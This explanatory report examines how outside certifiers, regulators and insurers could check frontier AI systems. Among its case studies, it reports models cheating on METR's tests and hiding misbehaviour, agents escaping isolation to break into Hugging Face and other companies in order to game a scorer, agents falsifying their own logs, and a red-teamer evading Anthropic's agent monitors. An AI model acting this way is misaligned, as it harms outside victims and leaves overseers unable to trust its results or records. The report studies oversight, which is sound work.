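A member state's authority designates each notified body after assessing its competence and independence. The body can't have helped to design the system or advised the company on it. For a biometric system, it studies the company's quality management and technical documents and can see the training data. It can run its own tests if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can demand access to the trained model only if it can't verify compliance in any other way.

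A notified body has much more power than a Californian auditor. Where the Act requires a notified body, a company can't lawfully sell the system in the EU without the body's certificate. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate after issuing it. It must give reasons for any refusal and report refusals and withdrawals to the national authority. Certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for products. Because the software changes every few weeks, the Act requires a new assessment after any substantial modification.

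None of this is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies and notified bodies can use the time to prepare. The notified bodies will need staff who understand both AI and products such as X-ray machines.

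### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly through its AI Office, and no notified body examines them. If a model may pose "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The Act doesn't require those developers to hire outside testers, but the Code of Practice commits its signatories to do so. Independent experts drew up the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must convince the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

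Under the Code, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. A minor update to an existing model might qualify. It can also skip them if it looked for suitable evaluators early on, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

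The first exception is sensible because it saves scarce experts for new dangers. The second is more worrying because a developer could offer unattractive terms, receive no good applications and release the model anyway. The developer would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, so the safeguard depends on whether officials there can tell a real search from a token one.

The developer chooses the evaluators, and they don't need a licence. But the Code requires them to have expertise in the risk and in testing models, and to protect the developer's secrets. In return, the developer has to give them enough access and time, and can't record or analyse their test runs without permission. Without the last rule, a developer could learn the questions and train its model to answer them safely. The evaluators' reports, where available, go to the AI Office as part of the developer's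 report on the model.

The Commission doesn't have to rely on those reports. Since August 2026, it has been able to inspect a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate one. Appointing experts is a useful alternative to licensing certifiers, because the private experts work for the regulator instead of the company under examination. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Touzet counts about 35 people available for enforcement, so the Commission probably can't use these powers very often.

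The powers also have gaps. Developers that put models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The duties apply only to models on the EU market, so they probably would not cover the experimental model in the Medicare breach.

### Promises from the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most powerful systems and committed his company to letting in outside evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026).

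This could be more valuable than an annual audit. Someone with an employee's access might see experimental models, read internal discussions and notice that a team had postponed a safety fix for the third time. An outsider with access to OpenAI's training logs in June might have spotted the Medicare breach before the company did. But evaluators may see a danger and have no power to stop a training run, and a strict enough confidentiality agreement would prevent them from warning anyone. A company can also end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. California's first proposal would remove that option by legally requiring the evaluator's presence.

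Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI went to Washington on 29 September to sign an accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. WilmerHale describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

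Unlike the September pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, the accord covers Google, Meta and xAI. Sending the auditor's findings to a board committee could also make it harder for executives to hide them. However, directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so they may give little weight to risks to people in other countries.

In December 2026, the Commission's supervision was the only one of these arrangements that gave an outsider a legal right to examine a frontier model. The table compares the Californian, European and voluntary schemes.

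| Scheme | Who is covered | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who approves the examiner? | Who sees the report? | What follows from a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Auditors and IVOs | No | The state registers auditors and designates IVOs | The audited company | No automatic penalty; it may matter in a lawsuit |
| EU, high-risk systems | Makers of certain products and sensitive systems | For many products and some biometric systems, once the delayed rules apply | A member state's authority | The company; the authority learns of refusals and withdrawals | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
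| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Normally, for those that signed the Code | Nobody; the developer chooses under the Code's criteria | The developer and the AI Office | The Commission can order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines |
| White House accord | Six companies | No legal duty | No state licence | No legal duty to show the government | No penalty under the accord |
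| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | No legal duty | No state licence | No legal duty to show the government | The company decides |

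## What can a certifier find out about an advanced AI system?

Under the laws and promises described so far, outsiders examine AI companies, but they can certify only what they can check. A certifier that types questions into a chatbot learns different things from one that reads the developer's logs, so the wording of a certificate should depend on the access the certifier had.

### What does each kind of access show?

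Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a criminal break into a bank's network. The simplest check is to send the model requests and read its answers, as any customer could. A working attack program would disprove the claim. The certifier learns much less from a refusal, because the model may lack the skill, or the developer may have trained it to refuse, in which case a criminal might find a wording that works. Short tests also miss a lot. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, which summarises a February 2026 workshop, notes that typical tests use a handful of prompts, while real failures emerge over long conversations, sometimes of hundreds of turns.

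A version of the model without safeguards lets the certifier test what the model can do separately from what it refuses to do. If this version can't write the attack program either, the developer's claim looks much stronger. If it can, protection depends entirely on the safeguards, and the certifier should concentrate on those. The developer can also share the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. This text might show, for example, that the model found the right answer and then gave a wrong one.

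A certifier with partial access to a model's internals can look for abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. For example, it might briefly train the model on very few examples of attack programs. If the model then writes good ones, it probably had most of the skill already. Access to the internals also helps investigate sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

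With full access to the weights, the certifier can run any of these technical tests and study any part of the model. But researchers can't yet interpret most of what happens inside a large model, and the certifier can't learn from the weights whether anyone at the company responds to alarms.

To check a company's internal safeguards, a certifier needs access to the company's staff and records, and a view of how it uses its own models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives an example. METR is a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they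 had also covered the researcher's notes, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same. Nobody could have learned either fact by questioning Anthropic's chatbot.

| Access | Claim a certificate could make | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | "The system refused these 500 requests" | A different wording might work |
| A version without safeguards | "We found no sign that the model has this skill" | The testers may not have got the best out of the model |
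| Some of the model's internals | "Our checks for hidden skills found none" | The checks may be too crude |
| Full weights | "Extensive retraining didn't produce the skill" | The company may have other, more dangerous models |
| Staff, records and internal use | "The company followed its written procedure" | The procedure may be poor, or the records incomplete |
| All of these, plus a public limit on risk | "The remaining risk is acceptable" | The estimate of the risk may be wrong |

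More technical access doesn't always let a certifier support a broader claim. To confirm that a company followed its written procedure, a certifier needs the company's records but doesn't need access to the model. To support the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, it needs both the records and access to the model. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because access can't determine that.

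METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to making such a judgement for several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

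This is much more useful than a test score because it covers the companies' own use of AI and their defences. But the pilot is voluntary, and any company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant. A licensed certifier with a legal right of access could be blunter.

### How do the proposed assurance levels grade confidence?

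Readers of a certificate need to know how thoroughly the certifier investigated. The most detailed proposal for telling them comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded it, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are terrible.

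| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Skills that take great effort to draw out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals; samples of logs; incident records; interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
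| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights of all models; any relevant record or employee; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to cheat |

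If a company secretly trained a second model with no safeguards, an AAL-1 auditor would examine the model it received and take the company's word that there were no others. An AAL-2 auditor might notice something odd in the records it sampled, but would probably miss the second model if the company kept it out of those records. An AAL-3 auditor would account for all the company's computing power and find a large amount missing. An AAL-4 auditor should find the model even if the company had falsified its accounts, because the auditor also checks the hardware.

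In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might be ready during 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

The scheme is valuable mainly because it makes auditors state what they have taken on trust. It grades access and effort rather than a measured error rate, so AAL-2 does not mean "90 percent reliable". It also shows how much the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs. With reports due every six months, their early work would probably resemble AAL-2, yet they would have to make the hardest claim in the first table, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

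Other professional standards are narrower. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that test AI, has a standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest and leaving evaluators free to choose their methods. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, bases its rules on AEF-1. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to use them.

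Governments have produced guidance too. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test. For instance, an evaluator who uses a multiple-choice biology exam to find out whether a model can help in a laboratory should explain why the exam would show that. The document also warns that a model may score too high if it saw the questions in training, or too low if the evaluator gives it unsuitable instructions.

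But the guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out designing new tests, attacking safeguards, interpreting results, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. A certifier could follow it and still have no agreed method for deciding whether an agent is safe to connect to the internet.

### Why did one test give three answers?

Even a skilled tester with good access can get a nearly unusable result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50 percent time horizon". This is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole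 day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it obtained hidden material that revealed the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
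| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

As a simplified example, suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent, so ten-hour tasks are beyond its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent, and they are well within it. If we leave out the cheating, the model has solved three of the remaining six, or 50 percent, so its horizon is ten hours. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time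 work.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's skill, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The cheating is itself important evidence for a safety certificate, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may also break the rules of a company's network. A certifier should therefore not reduce the results to one number.

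METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be correct, but a certificate based on it would have to disclose that some of the evidence came from the developer. If the law also required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, a certifier that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could pass or fail the model as it liked. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the measures and the criteria for success in advance, and a regulator could make this a condition of the licence.

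Good behaviour can also be hard to interpret. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to hide misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR thinks that only deep access to the developer's internal systems could show whether a well-behaved model is really safe.

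Another weakness of the evaluation was that OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

### When does a certificate go out of date?

A test result applies to one system under one procedure. The system includes the model and its standing instructions, settings, tools and safeguards, according to plans for a working group on biological tests from NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Changing any part of the system can make the result misleading.

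Suppose a certifier approves a chatbot in March. In April the developer trains the model further to improve its coding, and the model also gets better at finding security flaws. In May the developer gives the chatbot a web browser and a command line, which let it act on other people's computers even though its weights haven't changed. In June the developer's engineers start using a version that has fewer safeguards and can reach the company's internal servers. The certificate is still accurate for the March chatbot, but it covers little of the company's main risks in June.

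Brundage and colleagues warn that a certifier's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the system. If one of these changes significantly, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until it has reviewed the change. Some parts of the company also need checking more often than others. An auditor might examine the company's management once or twice a year, review each major training run or release when it happens, and use software to watch for changes in the system's daily behaviour.

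The hard part is defining a significant change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no consensus exists. Developers might postpone security fixes if every small update suspended the certificate. But if they could decide for themselves what was significant, they would have a reason to call most changes minor. A regulator could start by counting new tools, wider network access, weaker safeguards, and new uses inside the company as significant. Developers could make urgent fixes immediately and have the certifier review them afterwards.

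By this standard, neither Illinois's yearly audits nor the EU's four-year certificates for biometric systems ensure frequent enough checks to rely on alone. So the EU's rule requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification may matter more than the certificate's expiry date.

### What happens when the test itself causes harm?

To find out the worst a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it tools. This caused real damage in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse on the one public model among those tested. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate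 from each other found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days.

After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data from one of the companies and installed malware at another. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount these events and mention a more recent incident at Meta. They argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, and both he and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act.

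This is convincing for the Anthropic break-ins, which nobody detected at the time. It is less convincing for Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity. Licensing certifiers would not have been enough to reveal the Anthropic cases, because a certifier with AAL-1 access would have tested the models without seeing the logs of other people's tests. It would have needed a right to inspect those logs and a duty to check samples.

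The incidents also show a risk of relying on certifiers. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would give several competing private bodies access to dangerous models, and each could make the same mistake as Anthropic's contractor. A test connected to the internet can also damage computers in any country. A regulator that licenses certifiers should therefore examine the safety of their tests as well as the quality. Before each test, a certifier could have someone outside the testing team confirm that the agents can't reach outside networks. It could start with a few agents before launching thousands, and assign staff to watch the test and stop it immediately if necessary. The licence should make the certifier responsible for its contractors and require it to warn victims directly, including those abroad.

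Only some certifiers need permission to run the most dangerous tests. A small firm that checks documents or asks a chatbot questions could have a basic licence. Only firms with proven containment would be allowed to give tools to a model that lacks safeguards. The drawback is that fewer firms could do the most informative work.

A certifier should also check that its tasks have solutions, or at least that an agent can report that a task is impossible without failing the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions demand. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and that search led them to the other agents.

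### What did the outside inquiry add?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them, and published their report on 26 August.

The inquiry found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept false solutions. This corrected an earlier explanation, which Freedman and Hadfield were still giving in early August, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. A company that believed the earlier explanation might just hide its answers better, which wouldn't remove the motive.

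The inquiry also showed that a certifier can't always trust a developer's logs, even when the developer is honest. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators saw only small, obvious attempts, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Certifiers often rely on such records to confirm that a company followed its procedures, so developers should keep a copy that agents can't alter.

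The investigators planned to stay for two days. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a later visit they received almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, and substantially revised their report. A certifier entitled to only one visit and one sample would have published the earlier version.

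There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They say it made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have misled them. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost about that much. A certifier could get a more independent analysis by using another company's model, but it would have to send the developer's secrets to a competitor or run that model in a secure setting.

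OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It defined the period covered and could remove any private information from the report, although the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the attack. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

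The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover root causes and planned fixes, which METR says could take weeks or months. A certifier would need this information to responsibly renew a certificate after such an attack, but in August nobody outside OpenAI had a contractual right to look for it.

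## Does it matter who chooses and pays the certifier?

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI. A licensed certifier needs a steady income, which under the FRONTIER Act would come from the developers it examines. Those developers would also choose their certifier and could replace it.

Suppose a certifier finds that a developer's monitoring misses many of its AI agents' actions. If the certifier reports this, the developer may have to delay a release and may hire a different certifier next year. Even without a bribe or threat, the certifier's managers might decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough, or move the finding from the summary to an appendix.

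A certifier with few clients is under more pressure to please them. An accounting firm with 500 clients can lose one without much harm. But the FRONTIER Act would require only a handful of very large developers to hire an IVO, and an IVO with two clients would lose about half its income if one left. A developer can't easily threaten to leave, however, if only one other certifier has the necessary experts. This protection for certifiers would disappear as more of them entered the market.

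The independence rules in the FRONTIER Act and California's laws don't treat the ordinary fee as a conflict.

### What would certifiers compete on?

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods. It would probably produce faster and cheaper ones, because a developer gains if a certifier finishes in a week instead of a month. But it has less reason to pay for a method that finds twice as many faults, unless it fears an accident more than a delay.

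Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, explains why paid certifiers do well in some other industries. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, but the people endangered by an unsafe toaster are usually the ones who bought it. Buyers look for the UL mark, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't the developer's customers, so their preferences have little effect on its sales.

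Credit ratings are a closer comparison. A company that issues a bond pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade how likely the company is to repay its debt, and investors use the grade for free. The grades also have legal effects. Some pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, and insurers must keep more capital if they own bonds with lower grades. A high grade therefore makes borrowing cheaper, whether or not it is accurate.

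Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages. A Senate panel found that they kept doing so for months after the housing market had started to collapse, Insurance Journal reported in 2011. The panel called the sudden mass downgrades that began in July 2007 "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies, but it also blamed heavy borrowing, bad management and weak supervision. Four of its members dissented, according to Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

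Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings where a third agency, Fitch, had a larger market share. Many politicians had expected more competition to improve ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

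Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which makes it less likely that Fitch simply grew where defaults were harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, and that competition reduces those profits. Their study covers ordinary corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. The effect may differ between markets, since *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* suggests that competition can make ratings of government debt less inflated.

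Reputation would be an even weaker restraint on AI certifiers at first. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that a rating agency can take years to establish itself as credible. A new AI certifier has no established reputation to protect, and it might approve bad safeguards for years before an accident exposed the mistake.

### When does leniency pay?

A simple calculation shows how these pressures interact. All the figures are invented.

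Suppose a certifier earns $5 million from a developer. If it reports a serious weakness, there is a 40 percent chance that the developer will leave, so reporting costs the certifier $2 million on average. If it hides the weakness and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence, which costs it $20 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, hiding the weakness also costs $2 million on average. If the chance of detection is higher than that, a certifier that cares only about money should report the weakness.

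The next table varies the client's importance and the chance of detection. The licence is worth $20 million throughout, including the income from this client.

| Income from the client | Share of the licence's value | Detection needed to make strictness pay | Average gain from leniency at 5% detection | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | Above 2% | –$0.6 million | –$1.6 million | –$3.6 million |
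| $5 million | 25% | Above 10% | $1 million | $0 | –$2 million |
| $10 million | 50% | Above 20% | $3 million | $2 million | $0 |
| $16 million | 80% | Above 32% | $5.4 million | $4.4 million | $2.4 million |

A 10 percent chance of detection can be hard to achieve because several things have to happen before a certifier loses its licence. Suppose the regulator repeats one assessment in five, a repeat exposes a hidden weakness half the time, and officials revoke the licence in half of those cases. The overall chance is 5 percent. Leniency can also save work. If a superficial assessment costs $1 million less than a thorough one, deterring the certifier with the $5 million client takes a detection rate above 15 percent.

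More competition can make things worse in this model. If new rivals raised the chance of losing the client from 40 to 60 percent and halved the licence's value to $10 million, the break-even point for the same client would rise from 10 to 30 percent.

Most certifiers presumably care about honest work as well as money. But a regulator shouldn't design a system in which certifiers lose money by being honest, especially when it could stop developers from punishing them for it.

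### The Gujarat pollution audits

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this idea with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

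The old system had fairly strict rules. An audit team could take at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying only about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

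The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
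- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

To check auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories that had stayed in it. The engineers found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported 29 percentage points more. The gap was wider for soot and dust in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories complied, with most readings just below the limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it.

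The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, so the gap between the auditors and the engineers shrank from 29 points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories in the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour rather than just attracting more honest firms.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the increase in the share of readings that met the limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator seldom closed factories or cut off their electricity for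 slightly exceeding a limit, but it took or threatened such action in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but everyone in the new system got them at the same time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade if the engineers who repeat the readings started colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

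Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now assigns each factory's auditor, and the factory pays a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Random assignment and fixed fees should transfer to AI most easily because they don't depend on what the auditor measures. Repeat checks are harder to transfer. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, typically about ten days after the auditor. An AI regulator can't expect such a clean comparison because two honest certifiers could get very different results just by scoring a model's cheating differently, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If the certifiers' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might both choose the most conventional test and avoid a new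 one that could find more.

Some of an AI certifier's work is easier to check. Officials can rerun a stored test or confirm that the certifier read the logs it claims to have read. They could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With help from a few people at the developer, a regulator could add ten fake records of agents misbehaving to the logs and count how many the certifier found. This would test the certifier's diligence even if nobody knew the model's true level of risk.

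Another difference is that Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas there might be only three or four IVOs. Some of those could have conflicts of interest with particular developers, which might leave only one or two eligible for a random draw.

In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution only where factories expected serious penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly provide such penalties for poor safeguards. If Congress adopted Gujarat's audit reforms without fixing that, IVOs might report more honestly, but developers might ignore the reports.

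### Which safeguards are worth having?

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the evidence suggests | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choosing the most lenient certifier | It was part of the successful Gujarat package | Few certifiers are qualified, and better methods don't attract more clients |
| Pooled fees | Developers withholding payment or driving down the price | They were part of the same package | Developers still supply the money and may lobby for low fees |
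| Rotation | Certifiers becoming too close to a client | Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reports | Each new certifier has to learn how the company works |
| Repeat tests | Certifiers hiding faults without anyone noticing | They were part of the package, and there is tentative evidence that they helped by themselves | Competent testers can get different results |
| Limits on other business | Certifiers giving a mild report to win consulting work | US laws on accounting and credit ratings use them, but the conflict over the main fee remains | Few outside experts have no other ties to the industry |

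The first, second and fourth safeguards work best together. Without repeat tests, a certifier could take a generous fixed fee and do little work. Without random assignment, it could still profit from a reputation for leniency. And if the fixed fee is too low, even an honest certifier can't afford a thorough assessment.

Rotation is weaker because it doesn't change who chooses the next certifier. An auditor who must leave one factory still wants other factories to hire it. But rotation can help keep auditors from getting too close to a client. Research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even if they want to. Duflo and colleagues recommend assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn about the client. For AI developers, two or three years seems reasonable, since an IVO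 that was replaced every year would spend much of its assignment learning about the developer.

Random assignment gives up one advantage of a regulatory market, because a certifier can't win clients with a better method. The regulator could restore some of this reward by giving more assignments to certifiers that find planted faults or whose conclusions hold up later. Similarly, a Senate panel proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission rank credit rating agencies by accuracy, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Panel*. Developers should be able to reject a certifier for a stated reason, such as its work for a rival, but not because its last report was harsh.

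None of this would work well in an optional scheme like California's, because a developer that disliked its assigned certifier could do without one.

### Should insurers do the job instead?

Weil would replace certifiers with insurers. The law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and an insurer would have to assess a developer's safety before setting its premium. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when claims arrived.

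Fire insurers supported the creation of UL in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned down, so they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. US car insurers likewise fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Under Weil's plan, an insurance policy would cover the whole company for a year at a time. Starting a major new training run or releasing a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The insurer could require the company to fix its monitoring, and could cancel the policy if the company refused. The insurer could also hire a certifier, which would answer to a client that wanted an accurate assessment. Developers would get no safe harbour, and victims could collect even if the damages were more than the developer could pay.

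Sceptics doubt that insurers can price the risk, because there is little history of AI accidents. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which gives developers a reason to be open about their systems.

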